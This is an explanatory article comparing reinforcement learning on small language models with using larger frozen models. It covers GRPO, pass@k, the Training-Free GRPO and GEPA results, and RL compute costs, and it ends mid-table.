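# Reinforcement learning or a larger frozen model: which improves a language model more for its cost

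## The two routes and what diminishing returns means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. A small model may have under a billion weights, and a very large one over a trillion. Someone who needs better results on a task such as competition mathematics or software repair can change the weights of their current model, now usually through reinforcement learning (RL), or switch to a larger or better-trained model and leave its weights unchanged.

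Both routes cost money, and people disagree about which improves a model more for the price. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a Tencent paper, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) argued against reinforcement learning under the label "Diminishing Returns". The team said that the cost of training pushes researchers towards models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, while larger models often give more performance for the money, whether as free downloads or through an API (a paid connection to a model on someone else's computers). The team conceded that general-purpose models underperform in specialised domains. The label covers several claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

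### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The standard measure of a base model is pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text that the developer held back from training.

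Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule for what this costs. Running a model forward over one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as much again. Pretraining therefore needs about 6 operations per parameter per token:

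C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs roughly 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Answering a question with the finished model takes only the forward pass, about 64 billion operations per token for the same model, and this is its inference compute. (Some models run only part of their weights on any one token. For those, N counts only the part that runs.)

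Pretraining, which produces the larger model, also has diminishing returns. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute, allocated well, lowers it by about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. So a finding that RL gains get harder to achieve as training continues is not by itself a reason to prefer a larger model.

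Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, tuning on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each a question with a good answer, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like these.

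RL needs no demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the general problem as finding a policy, which an agent uses to pick actions, that earns the largest expected sum of rewards. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, each token is an action, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. Training scores the model's own attempts, called rollouts, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as a correct final number or a passed software test.

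It is a little odd that RL works better than imitation, since a model's own samples cannot contain new information about the task. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proves that, under idealised assumptions, RL and direct training on the same data give the same result. The paper finds most support for the explanation that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A simple checker is easy to learn, and RL then searches only among the models that would satisfy it. The experiments concerned summaries and human preferences, so the explanation applies to mathematics only by analogy, though mathematics problems with known answers are especially easy to check.

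The gains from RL can be modest. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after supervised fine-tuning and 51.7% after RL. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2%.

### One step of GRPO

That RL run introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes as the most common algorithm in published large-scale RL for reasoning models. Any such method needs a baseline, the reward to expect on a given question, because a reward of 1 means little without it. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same question.

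Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages across the group add up to zero. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that didn't affect the result.

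The update changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. To limit the change, the algorithm ignores any further gain once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion from its old value (usually 20% either way), and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question and used a learning rate of one millionth.

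In a toy version, the eight answers differ only in whether they use a method that works or one that fails, and one weight controls the log-odds of that choice. The model initially picks the working method 25% of the time. Averaged over the group, the gradient on that weight is 0.433, and a step of size 1 (far larger than in real training) raises the probability from 25% to 34%. The gradient here always equals the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as that share approaches 0% or 100%.

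If all eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 1, so every reward minus the mean is 0 and no answer has an advantage. The same happens when all eight are wrong. In both cases, the computer has generated and scored eight answers, but the rewards don't change the weights, and only the penalty for drifting can still change them.

A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 92% of groups of eight and about 53% of groups of 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as one reason GRPO runs use so many samples per question. Wolfe explains that more groups come out entirely correct as training proceeds, which also shrinks the useful part of each batch. A variant called DAPO discards those groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which takes more compute per batch but lets the model learn more from it.

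RL therefore tends to slow down on a fixed set of questions as the training signal fades. Harder questions restore the signal if the model sometimes answers them correctly. A stronger starting model has an advantage here because it will sample both right and wrong answers to questions that a weak model always gets wrong.

### What "frozen" means

A frozen model is one whose weights the user does not change, though its developer has usually trained it with a good deal of RL.

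The frozen model in the Youtu-Agent Team's paper was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already used GRPO in post-training V3, the first model in that family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through RL. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", a description that doesn't name the methods.

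The amount of RL inside such models has also grown. According to a figure Wolfe quotes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. These are outsiders' estimates, and those for the later quarters are especially uncertain, but even if they are off by a factor of two, a customer who rents a frontier model is paying for a great deal of RL.

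Comparing a small RL-tuned model with a frozen frontier model therefore almost always compares two models trained with RL. The user runs RL on a small model for a narrow task, while the developer has run much more RL on many tasks and spreads the cost over all its customers. Measuring the effect of size without RL requires comparing base models.

The user of a frozen model can still rewrite the prompt, add tools such as a code interpreter, or generate several answers and choose among them. The Youtu-Agent Team's method, for example, adds written lessons to the prompt. The developer may also continue training. OpenAI restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra on August 28, 2026, before the first version was on sale.

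### Counting correct answers: pass@1 and pass@k

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Answers vary between attempts, so careful evaluators average over many. The Youtu-Agent Team ran each problem 32 times and called the average Mean@32, which estimates pass@1 with less noise than a single attempt would.

The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n answers to a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible draws of k answers would contain no correct one:

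pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The final score is the average over all problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example with 50 correct answers out of 200. There pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.95. (The guide prints 0.94, which is what one gets from the tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.)

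The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter programming model in that 2021 paper, solved 28.8% of the test problems in one attempt and 70.2% within a hundred. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. A further-tuned version of Codex had a pass@100 of 77.5%, but it solved only 44.5% when the researchers chose the answer with the highest average token probability instead of running the tests. Pass@k is therefore a real capability only where a checker exists at the time of use. Elsewhere it mostly indicates what better selection or more training might achieve.

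### Four claims under one name

"Diminishing returns" to RL can mean any of these:

- Each tenfold increase in RL compute, meaning the computation spent on generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the weights, adds a fixed gain or a shrinking one.
- The gain has a ceiling, a score that the fitted curve approaches as RL compute grows without limit.
- The gain is smaller for larger models.
- A larger frozen model gives the same gain for less money.

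When each tenfold increase in spending adds the same gain, the gain per dollar falls steeply, even though progress looks like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. If going from $1,000 to $10,000 of RL adds ten points, those points cost $9,000, and the next ten cost $90,000.

A ceiling is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, since it means that beyond some point spending more no longer helps. The ceiling also depends on the model. If RL levels off at 60% for a small model and at 85% for a large one, it may make sense to run RL on the large one rather than leave it frozen.

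Whether larger models gain less depends partly on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in the share of errors removed. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% is 20 points and removes a third of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points but removes half of them. Strong models have few points left to gain, so almost any method will improve them only a little when measured in points.

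The claim about money is the one a buyer cares about, and it does not follow from the shape of the RL curve. Take an invented case. A small model scores 40% on some task. Spending $1,000 on RL brings it to 50%, $10,000 to 60% and $100,000 to 70%, so each tenfold increase adds ten points. A larger frozen model scores 60% from the start. The small model costs $0.002 per answer and the large one $0.02. To reach 60%, the buyer pays:

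| Answers needed | Small model with $10,000 of RL | Larger frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,200 | $2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 |

RL has sharply diminishing returns in every row, but the larger model is the cheaper way to reach 60% only in the first. The two routes cost the same at about 556,000 answers. If the larger model cost no more per answer than the small one, it would be cheaper at any volume, even if every dollar spent on RL brought the same improvement.

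### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison can show whether RL or model size caused an improvement only if the models match in family and generation, training data, tools, answer length, and total cost, including the cost of using them.

The *DeepSeekMath* results show how much model family can matter. The 7-billion-parameter model with RL scored 51.7% on MATH, against 35.2% for Qwen 72B, a general model ten times its size. Pretraining and fine-tuning aimed at mathematics had already brought the small model to 46.8% before any RL, which accounts for 11.6 of the 16.5 points between the two models. Crediting RL with the whole gap would overstate its effect. The opposite mistake is to compare an old small model with RL to a new large one and attribute a year or two of general progress to size.

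RL usually trains a model on questions much like the test, so its gains may not carry over to other questions. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, the two test sets where its headline gains appeared. The benefit also carried over to CMATH, a Chinese set outside the RL data, where the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. A frozen model has a related problem because its pretraining text may have included the test.

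Giving a model tools can improve it more than RL does. The supervised version of *DeepSeekMath* went from 46.8% to 57.4% on MATH when it could write and run programs, about twice the gain from RL.

Inference compute depends on answer length as well as model size. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens uses as much inference compute as a 128-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000. If RL has taught the small model to think at length, some of its gain comes from using more compute on every answer. To account for this, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a curve of scores across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. Two models are best compared at points on such curves where they use the same compute per answer.

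The total cost must include the RL run, hosting and every answer the model will give. The Youtu-Agent Team criticizes fine-tuning because each tuned model needs its own deployment, which is wasteful when requests are rare. In the invented example above, hosting fees would raise the break-even point. The price of an API answer normally includes a small share of the developer's pretraining and RL costs, plus a profit margin, while someone who tunes a freely downloadable model pays nothing for its pretraining.

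## A frozen 671-billion-parameter model against RL-tuned 32-billion-parameter models

In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the Youtu-Agent Team argued that RL takes a lot of compute, needs large amounts of labelled data, makes a model worse at tasks it wasn't tuned for, and brings diminishing returns. The team proposed using the prompt to teach a large frozen model the specialised work it is weak at, and reported that $18 of this teaching on a 671-billion-parameter model beat $10,000 or more of RL on 32-billion-parameter models.

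The scores do show that, but they are weak evidence against RL because the large model had most of its lead before the team spent the $18.

### Lessons in place of weight updates

The method copies GRPO's loop up to the point where GRPO would change the weights, and edits a list of written lessons instead.

1. For each practice question, the model writes a group of answers (five in the mathematics experiments) with the current list of lessons in its prompt. The list starts empty.
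2. A program marks each answer right or wrong. The method skips any group in which every answer got the same mark. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from those groups either.
3. The same model summarises each attempt step by step. It sees the mark and the correct answer, and it notes which lessons the attempt used and where the attempt went wrong.
4. The model reads the group's summaries together, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes changes to the list. This written comparison does the job of GRPO's numerical advantage.
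5. At the end of the batch, the model combines all the proposals into one revision, in which it can add, rewrite, merge or delete lessons. A lesson may have at most 32 words and should describe a strategy, with no calculations specific to one problem.

One of the team's examples is a geometry problem about two rectangles on a shared line, where the correct length is 104. Without lessons, the model drew the second rectangle on the wrong side of the line and answered about 106.9. With the list of 48 lessons in its prompt, it drew the figure correctly and reached an equation with two solutions, 104 and 294. It then ruled out 294 by applying a lesson about rejecting points that fall outside the segment.

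The practice set was 100 problems drawn at random from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection. The model went through them three times, making about 1,500 attempts in total and revising the list after each pass. This took six hours and used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, which cost about $18 at DeepSeek's prices.

The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for 2024 and 2025, which has 30 problems a year. The table below shows the percentage of attempts each model got right. Every model in it could run code while working on the problems.

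| Model | Added | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing | – | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (ZeroTIR) | $20,000 | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (SimpleTIR) | $20,000 | 59.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (AFM) | $10,000 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | Nothing | – | 29.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | Lessons | $4 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
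| Qwen2.5-72B | Nothing | – | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Lessons | $3 | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Nothing | – | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons | $18 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models, and the names in brackets are RL systems that other groups built on it. The costs are approximate. For ReTool, the team repeated the training and counted about 20,000 GPU-hours, which it priced at $0.50 each.

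### Where the lead came from

Without lessons, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was 13.0 points ahead of the best RL-tuned system on AIME 2024 and 8.1 points ahead on AIME 2025. Lessons widened the lead to 15.7 and 13.5 points. So 83% of the final lead on AIME 2024, and 60% on AIME 2025, came from choosing DeepSeek's model.

That supports the advice to rent the better model, at least for someone choosing between these two in October 2025, but it doesn't show that RL is a poor way to improve a model. The closest the table comes to a fair test of that is the pair of 32-billion-parameter models, which started with similar scores on AIME 2024, 29.1% and 29.6%. Lessons added 4.4 points to one, and RL added between 27.1 and 37.4 points to the other. On AIME 2025, lessons added 5.9 points and RL added between 10.2 and 36.7.

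RL also cost at least 2,500 times as much, so lessons gained far more points per dollar. But a 4.4-point gain is not enough for a buyer who needs 60%. The team stopped after three edits, so its results don't show how much a few thousand dollars of further lessons would have improved the small model.

Even this comparison is imperfect. AFM's training included distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger system, so RL doesn't account for all of its gain. The team ran Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode, which switches off long reasoning, so 29.1% may be well below what that model can do.

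In the headline comparison, Qwen2.5 is also about a year older than DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and Alibaba had already replaced it with Qwen3. DeepSeek had used RL on the model family that includes Terminus, so the comparison was closer to one between a newer model with RL from its developer and an older model with RL from someone else.

DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than Qwen2.5-32B, but it does only about 16% more arithmetic for each token. It uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, while Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its 32 billion.

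The result for Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest reason not to credit size. The model is from the same family and generation as the RL-tuned models and has more than twice their parameters, but using it frozen instead of applying RL to a smaller model would have given much worse results. It scored 13.5% and 9.6%, while the 32-billion-parameter models scored at least 56.7% and 33.3% after RL.

It also scored less than half as much as the untuned 32-billion-parameter model, which is strange, and the team doesn't explain why. Perhaps the 72-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the tool-calling format, in which case its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Either way, the table has one large frozen model that did very well and one that did very badly, which is too little evidence for a general rule about size.

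Scores can differ more between two models, even from the same developer, than they improve with the lessons. The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later release, which scored 71.0% and 61.8% before lessons and 73.1% and 63.2% after. Even with the lessons, it scored lower than V3.1-Terminus had without them.

The team's claim about generalisation has better support. ReTool, a model trained on mathematics, scored 18.3% on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, while the untuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 31.9%. Anyone tuning a model for one job should expect a similar loss. The frozen model scored 67.8% on WebWalkerQA and 73.3% on AIME 2025, but it used a separate list of lessons for each domain, so it never had to search the web with the mathematics lessons in its prompt. Being able to swap the lists so easily is an advantage. Specialised training does not always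 harm performance in other domains, however. MiroThinker, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for web research, scored 43.5% and 36.8% on the two AIME tests, above the untuned model's scores in non-thinking mode.

### How much the lessons did

The gain from lessons is small enough that luck matters. On a 30-problem test, 2.7 points is less than one problem, and 5.4 points is about one and a half. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem can't make up for having so few problems. The team also reports only one score for each setting and doesn't show how much it varies across repeated learning runs.

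With that in mind, the ablations (runs that leave out one part of the method) are still informative:

| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with tools | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Lessons the model wrote without practising | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Practice without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| One attempt per question instead of five | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

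A list of the same length that the model made up didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come just from having sensible advice in the prompt. Practice without correct answers, where the model can only compare its attempts with each other, raised the score by about a point. Most of the gain required both having the answers and comparing good attempts with bad ones. The model also made fewer tool calls as the list improved, which suggests that it was wasting fewer steps.

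On the full WebWalkerQA test, lessons raised the score from 63.2% to 67.8%. The team ran its web ablations on a sample of only 51 questions. In that sample, lessons lowered the pass@1 of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, from 27.5% to 25.5% but raised its pass@3 from 43.1% to 45.1%. The team concluded that a model must already be capable to benefit from lessons.

The sample has 51 questions, so each counts for about two percentage points. QwQ-32B went from 14 correct answers to 13 at pass@1, and from 22 to 23 at pass@3. DeepSeek's improvement on the same sample, from 66.7% to 68.6%, also amounted to one question. These results are compatible with the team's conclusion, but they could as easily be noise. The lessons did nothing to close the 20-question gap between the two models.

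### GEPA: prompts against weights in the same model

A better test of rewriting prompts against training weights uses the same model for both. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, using GRPO to train the weights and the paper's own method to rewrite the prompts.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) tests a prompt on three training questions, then uses a language model to write a better prompt based on the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback. If the new prompt beats the old one on those questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation question, even if its average is poor, and picks the next prompt to rewrite from these. This preserves unusual ideas long enough for them to become useful. On four tasks, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared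 with 6.1 points for a version that always rewrote the current best prompt.

| Qwen3 8B | Unchanged | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims across several articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
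| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts for GEPA comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GEPA used most of its rollouts to check candidate prompts, and needed between 79 and 737 for the learning itself.

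Nearly all of GEPA's lead in the average comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both involve searching for several documents. On the other four tasks, GEPA averaged 53.6% and GRPO 53.0%, but GEPA used far fewer rollouts.

On those two search tasks GEPA also had more information to learn from. Its written feedback named the documents that the system had still failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. The ability to use written explanations is a legitimate advantage of prompt optimisers over GRPO, but it means that the experiment compares detailed feedback with a score as well as changing prompts with changing weights. On AIME, where there is less to explain beyond whether the answer was right, GRPO scored six points higher, or nine answers out of 150, which isn't a large margin either.

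The GRPO results are also open to question. After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had improved HotpotQA by one point and made IFBench slightly worse, which is poor compared with other RL work. Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones alone. The model trained on 150 questions for HotpotQA, about 13 times each, and on only 45 for AIME, about 44 times each. They also added up gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these were full training steps, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times, and if they were slices of a batch, it did so about 1,200 times. The paper's description fits either reading, and the first would largely explain the flat results.

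The researchers tried to give GRPO a fair chance. They tuned the learning rate and other settings by hand, and used validation scores to decide when to stop training early. They also trained all of the model's weights on a simpler version of HoVer, and GEPA's lead was about as large, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap, at least on that task. Still, trying a few hand-picked settings on a small training set is a modest test of what RL can do.

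The same experiments also included another frozen model, GPT-4.1 Mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. With its original prompts it averaged 53.0% on the six tasks, four points better than Qwen3 8B after GRPO, as the Youtu-Agent Team would predict. But Qwen3 8B with GEPA's prompts reached 54.9%, beating GPT-4.1 Mini with its original prompts, and GPT-4.1 Mini with its own optimised prompts reached 65.2%. Anyone comparing a tuned small model with an untouched large one should first check how much of the gap is due to bad prompts.

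Prompts written for one model can also improve another. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by nine points. Weight updates are tied to the model that received them, so the owner of an RL-tuned model has to pay for training again to switch to a better one. Better models come out often, so this may be the strongest practical argument for optimizing prompts instead of weights.

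Prompt learning can overfit too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested an agent on command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first set of tasks and 195 after a second. The new text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks, and some of it seemed to contain details of the training examples. The study found that what GEPA had learned on one set of tasks hurt its performance on others (negative transfer). The Youtu-Agent Team's limit of 32 words per lesson and its ban on specific calculations are sensible precautions against overfitting.

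### Training the large model as well

Besides tuning a small model or using a large one frozen, one can tune the large one. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) did this in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, running RL with LoRA on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. For one experiment, they followed the Youtu-Agent Team's procedure of training on 100 DAPO problems and testing on AIME 2025. They compared RL alone, prompt rewriting alone, and a method that does both at once.

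In the combined method, each RL step uses three different prompts. The rollouts are used both to update the weights as usual and to identify the best prompt, which a fixed copy of the model then rewrites. Improving the prompts takes little extra compute because RL already requires the rollouts.

| Test | RL alone | RL and prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025 (a university-run mathematics contest) | 50.0 | 52.7 |
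| BeyondAIME (problems at or above AIME level) | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search questions, with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Prompt rewriting alone beat RL alone on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, and came slightly behind it on HMMT. These results are good evidence for the Youtu-Agent Team's position. When both methods started from the same strong model and used at most a few hundred mathematics problems, written lessons in the prompt were about as useful as RL. But on the search questions, prompt rewriting reached only 34.0%, ten points behind RL.

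Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL alone could catch up given more compute. Tripling the number of answers per question improved its scores on HMMT and BeyondAIME by only about 1% in relative terms, or less than half a point. This shows diminishing returns to RL from extra answers to the same few questions, though new questions might have helped more. Adding prompt rewriting was a much better use of the rollouts. Most of these figures come from single runs because of the cost, but the combined method's advantage on BeyondAIME held when the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

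### When telling a model isn't enough

For search, changing prompts worked much better than changing weights in GEPA's experiments, but much worse in those of Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that the two methods were free to change different things. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely in *WHALE*, using small models from the Qwen3.5 family. They let a language model rewrite the whole harness, the program around the small model that holds its prompts, formats its tool calls and decides when it must stop. To change the weights, they used a simpler relative of GRPO that samples eight answers to each question and trains the model on the correct ones.

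On search questions, rewriting the harness matched the best score from weight training with 5.8% as many rollouts. This comparison leaves out the compute used by the model that did the rewriting. Much of the improvement came from better retrieval. The share of attempts that found a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%, because the new code cleaned up the model's queries and controlled which documents came back.

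On mathematics, the result was reversed. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% on AIME problems after weight training and 0.4% after harness rewriting. At first, it ran out of space in 96% of its answers. The rewritten harnesses set length limits and asked for a final answer, but the model still kept writing until it ran out of space. Weight training cut the share of answers that ran out of space to 31%.

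Alternating between weight training and harness rewriting worked best. The model reached 24.8% on mathematics with the schedule Kim and colleagues used throughout, and 28.3% with a better one. Doing all the weight training first and all the rewriting afterwards gave only 15.6%. A little weight training also made harness rewriting more effective. After the first round of training, 4,608 rollouts of harness search raised the share of answers with a readable final result by 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 points from 46,080 rollouts on the untrained model. The mathematics scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its result on the test questions, but they did so for every method.

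This may explain why lessons suit a model like DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Its developer has already trained it to reason at length, stop in time and follow instructions, so a reminder to check the endpoints of a segment can have some effect. A weak model may fail to act on the same reminder. Zhang and colleagues likewise noted that their method needs a model good enough at following instructions and reflecting on its own mistakes.

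Results follow a similar pattern on tasks with many steps. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) tested a model on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It compared Reflexion, an earlier method that stores written reflections on past failures, with GRPO and with its own combination of GRPO and a list of rules. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

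| Method | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Written reflections | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| GRPO | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| GRPO and a list of rules | 61.5 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement here came from training the weights. The rules added 3.7 points on AlfWorld and 7.9 on WebShop, mainly by helping with longer chores that had several conditions to meet, but GRPO alone was still better at two of the simplest kinds of chore. When Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules early in training, progress slowed because the model had begun to make different mistakes from the ones the rules addressed.

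*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) also puts lessons into the weights. A model first learns from past attempts placed in its prompt, and distillation then trains it to behave the same way without them. The study compared this method with GRPO, which was limited to 448 attempts, on six text-adventure games. GRPO improved the average score, but the gain fluctuated throughout training. In one game, *Detective*, the model played much better with its past experience in the prompt, yet GRPO made little lasting progress. A few hundred attempts is very little for RL, because it has to work out from the score alone what a model could read in a written account of an earlier game.

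## What RL training costs at different model sizes

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* claims that cost keeps RL to models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. When the paper came out in October 2025, that was about right for university labs, and may even have been more than they could afford. As a general limit it was already out of date, because DeepSeek had run RL on a 671-billion-parameter model by January 2025 for a few hundred thousand dollars. Parameter count is a poor guide to cost, which depends more on how many tokens the model generates during training and how much experimenting is done before the final run.

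### Where the money goes

An RL step generates answers, scores them and updates the weights. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so updating the weights should make up three-quarters of the cost.

In practice the weight update makes up far less of the total. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the final stages of post-training. Generation took about eight times as long as the matching weight update, and the GPUs doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time.

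This is because a GPU can train on every token of an answer at once but must generate them one at a time, rereading the weights from memory for each one. Large batches help because many answers can share each read, but the GPU still spends much of its time moving data.

Long answers make this worse. Olmo's rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768. If a GPU works through a fixed batch, every answer that finishes early leaves an empty slot until the longest one ends. Morrison and colleagues estimate that filling these slots immediately, called continuous batching, avoided 54% waste. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on another open model, describes a system that also pauses generation briefly to load new weights and then continues the unfinished answers, so several versions of the model may write parts of the same answer. The system discards answers that span too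 many versions, to stop the training data drifting too far from the current model.

Tasks with tools take longer still. Lambert shows figures from one day of a Microsoft AI production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

Scoring takes almost no compute when a program can compare two numbers, but a language model that grades answers needs its own GPUs. In most of the runs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), one GPU in three was used only for scoring. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, found that graders that write out a judgement usually cost much more to run than those that only output a score. Frontier developers also pay for monitoring. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that checking models' reasoning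 adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference.

GRPO saves memory by omitting the second network that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses, but it doesn't always cost less overall. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. On command-line tasks, PPO did better with 128 rollouts per update, but GRPO had caught up by 2,048. When rollouts are expensive and the budget is small, the second network can save enough on rollouts to cover its own cost.

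*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts all this into one formula:

cost = steps × hours per step × number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour

Its example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each on 64 A100 GPUs. At $1.20 per GPU-hour, the run costs $9,600. But 45 seconds is only realistic for short answers. If each step took ten minutes, the same run would cost $128,000.

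### One run at three sizes

DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero makes a convenient template. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Assume an average of 8,000 tokens per answer (the limit was 32,768 and later 65,536). The model then wrote about 43 billion tokens, and the same run at three sizes looks like this:

| | 7B | 32B | 671B, sparse |
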